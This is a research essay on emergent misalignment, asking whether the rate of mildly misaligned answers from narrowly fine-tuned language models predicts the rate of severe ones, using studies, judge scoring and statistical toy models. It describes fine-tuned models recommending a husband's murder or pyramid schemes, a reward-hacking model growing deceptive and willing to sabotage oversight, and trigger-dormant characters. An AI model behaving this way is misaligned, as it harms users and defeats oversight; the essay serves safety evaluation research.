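# Do frequent mildly misaligned answers predict rare severe ones after narrow fine-tuning?

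## Models made misaligned by narrow training, and the question they are used to test

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers take a finished model and train it further on examples of one kind of bad work, such as code with security holes or wrong medical advice. Afterwards the model sometimes gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to that training. Some of these answers are only mildly bad, but a few recommend murder. Safety testers can easily measure how often the milder answers occur, but the severe ones may be so rare that an ordinary test never finds one. It would therefore be useful if the rate of mild answers predicted the rate of severe ones. Researchers can't assume that it does, but models with emergent misalignment are convenient for testing it.

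Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that its answers come closer to a set of examples. Many studies use a variant that needs fewer computing resources, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, the adapter, whose size depends on a number called its rank. For a block of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, full fine-tuning can change all 25 million numbers, while a rank-32 adapter has 320,000 trainable numbers and a rank-1 adapter has 10,000.

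### The insecure-code experiment

The effect was first reported in February 2025, and an extended account followed in *Nature* in January 2026. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for help with code, and the assistant replies with code that contains a security flaw and adds no comment. On new coding requests, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o rarely did.

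The fine-tuned GPT-4o also changed in ways that nothing in its training examples suggested. Betley and colleagues asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored user might try. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict this result. The eight questions, called the Betley questions in this report, are still the usual test.

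Three comparisons suggest that fine-tuning alone does not cause the broad misalignment. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show similar behaviour, and neither did models trained to stop refusing harmful requests (the "jailbreak" condition). The most informative comparison used the same insecure code, but the users in the examples explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching, and the broad misalignment did not appear. Betley and colleagues took this to mean that the intent implied by the examples matters as well as their content. They also produced broad misalignment by fine-tuning on lists of numbers that GPT-4o had generated when instructed to be evil. The lists contained many numbers like 666, but the training data did not include the instruction.

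The 20% rate comes from eight questions that the original team picked after the fact, for "showcasing interesting behavior", as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. On the 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. In a comment under a post by Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a reader notes that the insecure-code model scored 5.7% on the fixed set and the jailbreak model 5.2%, which is hardly a difference. A misalignment rate therefore depends on the list of questions as well as the model. Anyone who wants to predict severe answers from mild ones should count both on the same list, because otherwise the comparison is partly between questions.

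The harmful answers vary widely in severity. At the milder end, Turner and colleagues mention a model that advises users to start a pyramid scheme. At the other end, Betley and colleagues give an example in which a user writes about having had enough of their husband, and the model suggests having him killed.

### How an answer becomes a yes or a no

The standard scoring puts mildly and severely misaligned answers in the same class. A second language model, the judge, reads each question and answer and scores the answer for alignment and coherence. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* contains both prompts. For alignment, the judge (GPT-4o in the original study) rates how well the answer fits human values, from 0, "totally misaligned", to 100, "totally aligned". It can also label an answer as a refusal or as stray code. For coherence,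 it rates whether the answer makes sense as a reply, so a false or nasty answer can still get 100 if it is clear.

The researchers do not simply take the number the judge writes down. They look at the probability p(k) that the judge assigns to each possible number k and compute the weighted average:

score = Σ k·p(k) / Σ p(k)

They then drop every answer with a coherence score below 50 and count the remaining answers as misaligned if their alignment score is below 30. The misalignment rate is the misaligned share of those remaining answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most later studies have kept this convention. It has known faults because judges make mistakes and some answers that count as misaligned are merely poor or off topic, as *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (2026) documents.

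For the prediction question, the bigger problem is that the cut-off discards information about severity. An answer that scores 29 counts as much as one that scores 2, and an answer that scores 31 doesn't count at all. Suppose two models each give 20 misaligned answers in 100, but one model's misaligned answers all score about 25 and the other's all score about 3. Both models have a misalignment rate of 20%, which is often the only number reported.

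Some studies use the raw scores instead, but a raw score is not quite a measure of severity either, because it is an average weighted by the judge's probabilities. A score of 25 can mean that the judge put all its probability on 25, or that it put 75% on 0 and 25% on 100. In the second case, the answer may be a dark joke, or terrible on one reading and harmless on another, rather than moderately bad.

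### Strength and gravity

"Severe" can refer to an answer's strength, meaning how fully it shows a bad behaviour, or to its gravity, meaning how much harm that behaviour could do.

The benchmark that Domingues and colleagues built illustrates the difference between how strongly an answer shows a misaligned behaviour and how grave the answer is. It scores eight behaviours separately, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination, deception, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each behaviour has its own rubric, where 0 is the strongest form of that behaviour, 50 is a partial case and 100 is full alignment. The scores therefore measure strength, while gravity depends on which behaviour is being scored. A shamelessly flattering answer could score near 0 for sycophancy and do little harm in most conversations. A hedged, half-complete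 answer about making a nerve agent might score 50 and would be far more worrying.

The original alignment score combines strength and gravity. The judge is prompted to rate how well an answer fits human values, which sounds more like strength, but Betley and colleagues' methods describe the same score as rating the "degree of harm" in the output, which sounds like gravity. The prompt doesn't specify how to weigh a wholehearted endorsement of something petty against a timid suggestion of something lethal, and the resulting score doesn't show how the judge weighed them.

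The prediction question has two versions. The first is whether weak forms of a behaviour predict strong forms of the same behaviour, such as whether a model that often hints that AIs are superior to humans will occasionally declare that AIs should enslave humans. The second is whether misbehaviour on minor matters predicts misbehaviour on grave ones, such as whether a model that often gives shady money tips will occasionally help with a killing. The first link seems easier to believe in, since a single tendency could produce both the hint and the declaration. The second requires quite different behaviours to rise and fall together. Evidence for either link is weak evidence for the other, and safety testers usually care more about the second.

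### Why count minor failures at all

The question matters in practice because tests can miss rare behavior that will appear in deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a model does something terrible once in 100,000 answers, a test with 1,000 answers has about a 1% chance of catching it, but a service that gives a million answers a day will produce it about ten times daily.

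More testing helps, but it can still miss very rare failures. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real past conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. They analysed some 1.3 million conversations in all, and their predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. But they forecast each misbehaviour from its own rate in the simulation, so they could not forecast one that never appeared there. They expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 3 in 100,000 conversations. They point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

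Researchers therefore look for a precursor, which is a frequent, less serious behaviour whose rate helps to predict a rare, serious one. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes the search for "early warning signs of misalignment" as part of the company's safety research. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) compares precursor measurements with how often AI agents fail in long tasks. It reports results for two models that it presents as representative. Over 20 scenarios per model, the correlation was 0.81 for Kimi-k2.5 and 0.82 for GLM-4.7. These correlations are high, but they concern failures that occurred in testing. They are encouraging, but they do not directly test whether precursors predict the more severe failures that researchers hope to anticipate.

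To test whether the rate of mildly misaligned answers predicts the rate of severe ones, researchers have to measure both, and in an ordinary, well-behaved model severe answers are too rare to measure. In a model deliberately made misaligned, both kinds can be common enough to count. Researchers can train many such models, count the mild and severe answers from each, and check whether the models that give more mild answers also give more severe ones.

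If mild answers predict severe ones in these models, the same may not hold for ordinary models, which may fail for different reasons than models trained on bad data. Betley and colleagues also warn that their tests may not predict a model's ability to cause harm in practice. I think a negative result would be easier to interpret. If mild answers fail to predict severe ones even here, where both are plentiful, there is little reason to trust them as predictors in models whose severe answers don't show up in testing.

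### Models that misbehave often enough

The first models were not ideal for this kind of counting. GPT-4o's weights are not public. The most misaligned open model in the original study was a version of Alibaba's Qwen-Coder-32B trained on insecure code. It gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time, and a third of its answers were incoherent.

Turner and colleagues tried to build better "model organisms", a biology term for species, such as fruit flies, that are convenient to study. They replaced the code with three sets of plain-text advice: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. In each example, a user asks an innocent question and the assistant gives a harmful reply. Qwen-32B models trained on these sets gave misaligned answers to the eight Betley questions between 18% and 39% of the time, and more than 99% of their answers were coherent. The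 method also worked on nine models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, the smallest with half a billion parameters, though Gemma was harder to misalign. Training only a rank-1 adapter in a single layer of Qwen-14B still produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time with the sports data, 16% with the medical data and 21.5% with the financial data.

A critic in the comments objected that these datasets are closer to the test questions than insecure code is, since going from bad medical advice to bad relationship advice is a short step when the model is giving advice in English both times. Turner and colleagues replied that going from recommending the wrong vitamin to recommending a husband's murder is a considerable jump. They had also checked whether the models were just repeating their training topic, and for the sports data 90% of the misaligned answers had nothing to do with sport.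 The objection matters less here than it does for the claim that misalignment spreads broadly, because a test of prediction mainly needs many mild and many severe answers. It may still affect how the mild answers should be interpreted. Some of them could come from the trained habit of giving bad advice extending to a neighbouring topic, while the severe answers come from something else. In that case there would be no particular reason for the two rates to move together.

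The gain in coherence matters because excluding a third of a model's answers as incoherent may remove mild and severe answers in different proportions. It also makes rates harder to compare. If the 6% for Qwen-Coder is a share of all its answers, it is about 9% of the coherent ones. At 99% coherence, the two percentages are nearly the same.

Suppose, for illustration, that one misaligned answer in 100 is severe, and that a researcher wants to see 30 severe answers before trusting an estimate. If a model is misaligned 40% of the time, one answer in 250 is severe, so the researcher needs about 7,500 answers. If it is misaligned 6% of the time, the researcher needs about 50,000, and the judge has to score each one. A test of prediction needs many such models, with different training data and sizes. It also needs repeats of the same training run, because a new random seed can change the rates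 too.

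## Theory: when a mild rate can predict a severe rate

Every severe answer is also a misaligned answer, so the severe rate is the product of two numbers:

severe rate = misalignment rate × severe share

Here the misalignment rate covers mild and severe answers together, and the severe share is the fraction of misaligned answers that are severe. A model that is misaligned in 20% of its answers, with a severe share of 5%, gives a severe answer 1% of the time. Testers usually don't know the severe share. If they use the share measured on another model, the forecast is only as reliable as their reasons for expecting the two models to have similar shares.

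If the same share of misaligned answers were severe in every model, testers could estimate that share once, on a model with plenty of severe answers, and multiply any other model's misaligned rate by it to predict the severe rate. Ranking two models by severe rate doesn't require equal shares. Suppose model A gives misaligned answers 10% of the time and 5% of those are severe, so its severe rate is 0.5%. If model B gives misaligned answers 20% of the time, its severe rate is higher than A's as long as more than 2.5% of its misaligned answers are severe. If only 2% are, B's severe rate is 0.4%, which is lower than A's even though B is misaligned twice as often.

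Workplace safety has a famous example of a fixed share. In the 1930s Heinrich used insurance data to argue that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury, as *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* recounts. A later version of his ratio has only ten minor injuries for each major one. Critics have also attacked the statistics.

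For language models there is already some evidence against a universal share. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models and had judges score the severity of each error from 0 to 4. Wang then used a formula from seismology, log₁₀ N = a − b·m, where N is the number of errors of severity m or more. A smaller b means that the number of errors falls more slowly as severity rises. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were both wrong 58.6% of the time, but their values of b were 0.66 and 1.12. In the fitted tail, each extra point of severity cuts the number of errors by a factor of about 4.5 for DeepSeek and 13 for Ministral. Of the 210 possible pairs of models, 31 had nearly equal error rates but clearly different values of b when language models scored the errors, and 85 did when humans scored them. The values of b deserve some caution, because they correlate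 only weakly with a simpler measure of how much of each model's error mass is severe (rank correlation 0.13). The study also measured factual errors, not misaligned answers. Still, the result makes it hard to assume a constant share without checking.

Narrow fine-tuning can also change a model's share, because it is a form of further training. According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), the shape of the tail of a model's risk scores is a property of that model, and further training can change it.

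### Switching, shifting and separate causes

Suppose a lightly fine-tuned model gives 6.7% misaligned answers and 0.023% severe ones, while a more heavily fine-tuned version gives 30.9% misaligned answers. The rate of severe answers a tester should expect from the heavier version depends on how the extra fine-tuning changed the model.

Fine-tuning may have changed only the probability that any given answer comes from a misaligned mode rather than an ordinary one. If the misaligned mode has a fixed mix of mild and severe answers, the mild and severe rates both grow by the same factor, 4.6, and the severe rate becomes 0.11%.

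Fine-tuning may instead have made every answer a little more severe. Suppose severity follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, fine-tuning moves the mean, and an answer counts as misaligned above 1.5 and as severe above 3.5. With the mean at 0, 6.7% of answers are misaligned and 0.023% are severe. With the mean at 1, the cut-offs are only 0.5 and 2.5 standard deviations above it, so the rates rise to 30.9% and 0.62%. The misalignment rate has grown 4.6 times, as before, but the severe rate has grown about 27 times. The severe rate grows more because a bell curve falls by a larger factor with each step away from the mean. Moving the mean up by 1 therefore multiplies the height of the curve at severity x by e^(x − 0.5), which is 2.7 at the lower cut-off and 20 at the upper one.

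The third possibility is that mild and severe answers have separate causes. The mild ones might come from a habit of careless advice and the severe ones from something like hostility to people. If the extra fine-tuning strengthens the habit but does not change the hostility, the severe rate stays at 0.023%, and the severe share falls by the same factor as the misalignment rate rises.

| Per 100,000 coherent answers | Misaligned | Severe | Severe share |
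|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter fine-tuning | 6,681 | 23 | 0.35% |
| Heavier, by switching | 30,854 | 107 | 0.35% |
| Heavier, by shifting | 30,854 | 621 | 2.0% |
| Heavier, with separate causes | 30,854 | 23 | 0.08% |

A tester who knows only the misalignment rates can't tell the last three rows apart, although their severe rates differ by a factor of up to 27.

These are toy models, and each fails under some conditions. Under switching, the severe rate is a constant multiple of the misaligned rate only if the ordinary mode contributes nothing to the misaligned count. If the judge wrongly marks 3% of ordinary answers as misaligned, and the chance of the misaligned mode goes from 5% to 20%, the measured misalignment rate rises by a factor of 2.9, while the severe rate quadruples. A higher measured rate still indicates a higher severe rate, but no fixed factor converts one to the other.

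The effect of shifting depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If the tail is exponential, so that each step up in severity cuts the number of answers by the same factor, then moving the mean by 1 multiplies both rates by 2.7 and leaves the severe share unchanged, so shifting would look just like switching. In *ERRORQUAKE*, an exponential was the best fit for only 4 of the 21 models, and a stretched exponential fit most of the others best.

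Predicting the severe rate from a shift in the mean also depends on the spread. With the mean at 0, widening the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2 makes 10.6% of answers misaligned and 0.18% severe. Moving the mean to 0.25 with the standard deviation still at 1 also makes 10.6% misaligned, but only 0.06% severe. So if some kinds of bad data make a model more erratic as well as worse, two models with equal misalignment rates can differ threefold in their rates of severe answers. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes an experiment that would help here. It would fine-tune a model on harmful data while keeping its answers in other roles close to the original, then test whether the default assistant still moves towards harmful characters once its responses stay stable.

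Average scores can't distinguish switching from shifting either. *Bayesian inference of population prevalence* gives an example from experimental psychology with two simulated groups. In one, everyone has an effect of around 4. In the other, three quarters of the people have an effect of about 0 and a quarter have one of about 16. A standard test finds no difference between the group means. Switching and shifting can likewise produce the same mean alignment score, so telling them apart requires the whole distribution of scores.

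Shifting also requires a single scale on which a mild answer is partway to a severe one. Strength provides such a scale, but gravity hardly does, because recommending a pyramid scheme isn't a milder form of recommending murder. Switching can account for answers that differ in gravity, since a nasty character might well recommend both.

### The persona account

The best-known explanation of emergent misalignment fits this picture of a nasty character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025; a different Wang, at OpenAI) argues that a model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of people, including unpleasant ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the personas that make bad advice more likely. Those personas have other habits too, so the model also misbehaves on other topics.

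To find the personas, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They looked for features that became more active when GPT-4o was fine-tuned on wrong answers, then turned these up and down. The feature that affected misalignment most is active on the speech of morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in this feature's activity also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

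A persona could work by switching, where the model plays a villain in some answers and not in others, or by shifting, where it plays a slightly villainous character all the time. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) comes closest to testing which is right. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B identical texts under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and recorded the differences in the model's internal activity. These differences gave a small set of directions that existed before any harmful fine-tuning. Adding them to the original model at five increasing strengths produced misalignment rates of 0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%. Removing them throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut the rate from 27.7% to 0%, whereas removing random directions left it at 27.5%.

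The smooth rise with dose is consistent with both shifting and switching, because a gradual change in the probability of switching would give the same curve. The removal experiment doesn't distinguish them either. After the removal, the alignment scores gathered in a single spike at the high end, instead of keeping their old spread without the bad tail. Nadaf notes that this could come from removing a shared route to misalignment (switching) or from a general lift in alignment (shifting). The severe share at each dose would do much to settle the question, but the results give only the share of answers scoring below the usual cut-off of 30, from a judge that used only about ten different score values. All of the results come from one model, and the removal also wiped out the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

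Even if one internal direction controls misalignment, the OpenAI results suggest that the mix of mild and severe answers can vary. Turning up the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while turning up a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Behavior also varied with the training data. Models trained on subtly wrong advice recommended illegal acts less often than models trained on obviously wrong advice, and models trained on insecure code were more inclined to talk about control or to violate privacy. If illegal recommendations count as severe, then the severe share depends on which bad data the model saw, even though the same toxic persona is active in all of these models.

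Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, also found several features involved in four open-weight models, among them jailbreak personas, deception and manipulation. Steering a single feature could raise an aligned model's misalignment rate to 62%. With several such features, two models can reach the same overall rate through different ones. Domingues and colleagues found models with matching rates and quite different behaviours, though with a strong common component.

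### How much do the causes overlap?

Researchers disagree about how much of their internal mechanism different misaligned models share. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked its attention heads, the components that move information between words, by how much each contributed to misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's outputs cut misalignment from 39% to 23% in the medical model, from 51% to 13% in the financial one and from 42% to 11% in the sports one. These are large reductions, but the test had only nine questions, and the remaining misalignment must come from somewhere else. Nadaf found strong sharing among models trained on the same three topics, with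 a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, got much lower figures when they compared the directions behind misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B models trained on code, medical, financial and sports data. The closest pair, code and medical, had a similarity of 0.27, and the other pairs were between 0.03 and 0.12. Repeating the code training with new seeds gave directions with similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so the low values aren't just noise. Part of the disagreement comes from measurement. A model's activity varies far more in some directions than in others, which makes unrelated directions look alike, and Drake and Eberstadt correct for this. The correction lowers the similarity between their financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04.

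Interventions are a better guide than similarities, and their effects also depend on the training set. When Drake and Eberstadt removed a medical model's own direction, its misalignment fell from 21% to 10%. Removing the code model's direction instead produced no similar drop. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a medical version of Olmo-3.1-32B. Removing its own direction cut its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence for any stable internal signature.

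I think models trained on different kinds of bad advice probably share many of their internal mechanisms, and share fewer of them with models trained on code. A factor for converting mild rates to severe rates, fitted on some advice models, might therefore work on other advice models, but there is little reason to expect it to work on code models.

The clearest evidence for separate causes concerns the difference between volunteering bad answers and complying with bad requests, not the difference between mild and severe answers. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights a model needs to comply with harmful requests once a user has got past its refusals. They found that about one weight in 100,000 or fewer was involved. Setting these weights to zero sharply reduced compliance, and zeroing weights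 identified with malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The team then used the same method to find the weights behind emergent misalignment. Zeroing those weights before fine-tuning reduced the later misalignment, often even when they had been identified with a different training topic. But zeroing the harmful-compliance weights did not reduce emergent misalignment.

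So the rate of mildly misaligned answers to innocent questions may be a poor predictor of how often a model helps with malware or weapons, which is what many safety testers mean by a severe failure. The same experiments give more reason to expect a mild rate to predict a severe one within each kind of failure, because the same weights contribute to several types of harm. But they don't show that the ratio of mild to severe harm stays constant.

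Some precursors can fail completely for some training sets. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each model whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fitted it better. The models trained on financial, medical and sports advice picked the misaligned AI in 96% to 100% of trials. The models trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice picked the aligned AI every time. A tester who used self-description as the precursor would therefore have cleared the security advice model, even though it gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries on 97% of the test questions.

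A mild rate can predict a severe rate even without a shared cause. If unrelated mechanisms produce the mild and severe answers but both strengthen with longer training, the mild rate will track the severe rate across the checkpoints of one training run. The prediction holds as long as only training length varies, but it may fail when the data changes.

### Counting the same answers twice

If we correlate the rate of "mild or worse" answers with the rate of severe ones across many fine-tuned models, the result is biased toward finding a relationship, because every severe answer counts toward both rates.

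The size of the problem is easy to work out. Let the mild and severe rates vary across models with no connection between them, with standard deviations s_M and s_S. The correlation between the combined rate and the severe rate is then

s_S / √(s_M² + s_S²)

The correlation from overlap alone is 0.71 if both rates vary equally, 0.32 if the severe rate varies a third as much as the mild rate, and 0.10 if it varies a tenth as much. The overlap hardly matters in ordinary models, where severe answers are very rare. It matters most in models with many severe answers, which are the ones researchers build for this kind of test.

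Statisticians have long known about this family of errors. As *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* recounts, Karl Pearson showed in 1897 that if three unrelated quantities x, y and z have the same relative variation, the ratios x/z and y/z have a correlation of about 0.5. *When normalization induces correlation* also found a correlation of about 0.5 after subtracting the same random quantity from two independent ones in a simulation of 1,000 individuals.

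Some misalignment studies create a problem similar to Pearson's by dividing by all answers, including incoherent ones, which lowers a model's mild and severe rates by the same factor. Differences in coherence between models will then make the two rates rise and fall together, even if the rates among coherent answers are unrelated. Drake and Eberstadt deliberately divide by all answers to be conservative, which is sensible for their purpose, but a test of whether one rate predicts the other should use only coherent answers.

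The first step in fixing the overlap is to use disjoint bands, for instance counting an answer as mild if it scores between 15 and 30 and as severe if it scores below 15. But the mild rate can then fall as a model gets worse, because answers move from the mild band into the severe one. In the shifting example, the mild band holds 30% of answers both when the mean is 1 and when it is 4, but the severe rate is 0.6% in the first case and 69% in the second. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by also reporting the total misalignment rate. In this example, the ambiguity can't arise while the total is below 50%.

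Even when the mild and severe bands don't overlap, both counts come from the same set of answers. A judge that is slightly too harsh will move answers from the mild band to the severe one, and one unusual question can supply half the answers in each band. It is better to measure the mild rate on one set of questions and the severe rate on another.

The questions need to be chosen carefully, because fine-tuning doesn't affect them all equally. Li and colleagues measured how far 822 chatbot prompts lay from the training data in the original model's internal activity. The fine-tuned model gave worse answers to prompts nearer the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the rank correlation between distance and how bad the answers were averaged −0.73. They averaged scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out noise, so the link is presumably weaker for single prompts,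 though still strong enough to spoil a comparison. If the mild questions are all close to the training topic and the severe ones far from it, the forecast will be too high, by an amount that differs between training sets.

Finally, a forecast must be tested on models that were not used to fit it, because a researcher who is free to choose the cut-offs, questions and curve can fit almost any dozen models. Closely related models must all go in the fit or all go in the test. Ten seeds of the same medical fine-tune, for example, are nearly identical, so a formula fitted on nine of them will predict the tenth well even if it fails on other fine-tunes.

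### Ranking, calibration and ruling out

A mild rate could support three claims, which need very different amounts of evidence. The first is that one model is safer than another, which would let a developer choose between them. The second is a calibrated estimate of the severe rate, such as one severe answer in 50,000. The third is that a model with a low enough mild rate won't give severe answers at all.

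Wang's *ERRORQUAKE* shows how much the first two can differ. For each of 21 models, Wang fitted the severity curve to errors on easy questions and extrapolated it to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. This avoids the overlap, because the questions are different and each prediction uses only the model's own easy answers. The rank correlation between predicted and actual counts was 0.44, which is better than chance but well below the 0.75 threshold Wang had set in advance. The predictions were also poorly calibrated. Only 4 of the 21 were within a factor of 1.5 of the true count, and 17 were too low. The slopes on easy and hard questions were about the same on average, but hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity, and it was impossible to predict how many more from the easy answers.

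A calibrated forecast for misaligned models also requires choosing a curve that relates the misalignment rate to the severe rate. A tester who measured the severe share in the lightly fine-tuned model above and assumed switching would predict a severe rate of 0.11% for the more heavily fine-tuned one. If the model was actually shifting, the real rate would be 0.62%, nearly six times higher. Assuming shifting when the model was switching would make the forecast nearly six times too high. Under shifting with a fixed spread, each misalignment rate corresponds to exactly one severe rate, so calibration is possible if the tester knows that the model is shifting and knows the spread. Using a chain of several severity levels makes each jump shorter but requires more assumptions about how the levels are linked.

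Ruling out is the hardest claim to support, because it depends on the far tail, where shifting, switching and separate causes give the most different predictions. Suppose a model's misalignment rate is only 0.1% and it gives a million answers a day. Under shifting, with the cut-offs used above, its severe rate would be about 2 in 10 million, or one severe answer every five or six days. Under switching with a severe share of 4%, it would be 1 in 25,000, or 40 severe answers a day. With separate causes, the 0.1% puts no useful limit on the severe rate.

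A model can be misaligned even when its measured mild rate is zero. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on coding problems. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, and its toxic-persona feature was more active than before. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes learned characters that stay dormant in standard tests and appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. A model with such a character could give no mild or severe misaligned answers in testing and still give both in use.

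## Evidence from single models: how answers spread from mild to severe

Switching should split a single model's scores into two clusters, with ordinary answers near the top of the scale and bad ones well below. Shifting should instead produce one continuous spread, with fewer answers at each step towards the severe end.

### One slope or two clusters?

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, compared score distributions before and after narrow fine-tuning. They trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 5,900 examples of wrong advice about cars, careers or education. They asked each model 44 questions, ten times each, and a judge scored the answers from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). Scores below 3 counted as misaligned. More than 95% of answers were aligned before the fine-tuning, and more than 40% were misaligned afterwards.

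The paper describes the change as a "substantial mass of low-scoring completions", which could mean either a long slope or a second cluster. Its main comparisons changed little when the team moved the cut-off slightly or used average scores instead. We'd expect this if few answers scored close to 3, but a shift of the whole distribution could produce the same result.

Standard deviations are more informative here. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code and asked it the eight Betley questions in three versions: as plain text, with a request for an answer in JSON (a data format), and with a template for the answer. A judge scored how harmless each answer was, from 0 to 100. For the template version of the question about how to make a quick buck, the mean score was 73.7 and the standard deviation was 37.1.

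That standard deviation is very large. Scores from 0 to 100 with mean m can't have a standard deviation above √(m(100 − m)), which is 44 in this case, and they reach that maximum only if every answer scores either 0 or 100. If the scores had thinned out along a simple power curve from 100 down to 0, with the same mean, the standard deviation would have been about 20. So the model seems to have answered this question usually harmlessly and sometimes very harmfully, with relatively few answers in between.

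The base model, which has had no chat training, had a mean of 86.6 on the plain version of the same question, not far above the fine-tuned model's 79.8. But the fine-tuned model's answers were much more extreme, with a standard deviation of 32.2 against the base model's 18.4. Answers to other questions look less like switching. With a template, the question from the user who has had enough of their husband had a mean of 81.7 and a standard deviation of 22.4, well below the maximum of 39 for that mean.

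A mean and a standard deviation can't show how bad the bad answers are. The quick-buck figures would fit a model that scores 0 on one answer in five and about 92 on the rest, or one that scores about 21 on one answer in three and 100 on the rest. If "severe" means a score below 15, all of the first model's bad answers are severe and none of the second's are. The two clusters are evidence that the model switches between good and bad answers, but they don't show what share of its answers are severe.

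A model trained on legal data seems to have had more answers in the middle. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored its answers from an earlier study. When they used the number that the judge, GPT-4o mini, wrote down, 26.9% of the coherent answers scored below 30 and 42.0% scored 30 or below. About 15% therefore scored exactly 30, more than a third of all those scoring 30 or below. Judges tend to give round numbers, so a score of exactly 30 probably means "around 30", but these answers still fell between fine and as bad as possible.

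Two models are too few to conclude that code produces switching and advice produces shifting, especially since the judges and scoring prompts also differed. The pile at 30 does show that a judge's habits can create spikes in a histogram of written scores. When Gupta and colleagues averaged over the judge's probabilities instead, 32.7% of the answers fell below the line, and it no longer mattered whether a score of exactly 30 counted.

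### How much depends on the question

The insecure-code model's average score ranged from 73.7 to 99.98 across the 24 versions of the questions. Asking for JSON nearly eliminated the harmful answers to one message. The model averaged 83.0 (standard deviation 28.9) when the user wrote only that they felt bored, and 99.98 (standard deviation 0.09) when the same message came with a request for JSON.

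In Zhang and colleagues' results, five of the 24 question versions account for 61% of the total shortfall, measured by adding up how far each version's average score fell below 100. But assuming each version had the same number of answers, differences between the versions' averages make up only about 16% of the variance in scores. The other 84% is variation among answers to the same version. So the question strongly affects how likely a very harmful answer is, but even on the worst questions most answers were harmless.

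Changing the whole list of questions matters too. The same team trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, using several training schedules, and averaged the scores over the runs:

| Questions | Average harmlessness | Average alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,414 typical user questions, sampled | 68 | 34 |
| 24 versions of the Betley questions | 48 | 38 |
| 320 questions from a harmfulness benchmark | 22 | 18 |

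On the typical user questions, the answers scored much worse on alignment than on harmlessness, presumably because many gave bad advice on matters where it does little damage. On the benchmark questions, both scores were low. The two lists again show the difference between strength and gravity. A tester who used only the alignment score would see a gap of 16 points between them, but the gap in harmlessness was 46 points.

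Paulo and colleagues split their 44 questions into everyday advice, the model's opinions and worldview, and safety. The model trained on bad career advice generally gave misaligned answers most often to the safety questions, which include what to do about a pan of burning oil and whether to worry about a four-year-old who may have swallowed a button battery. The team thinks this is because the safety questions ask for advice, which makes them the most similar to the training data.

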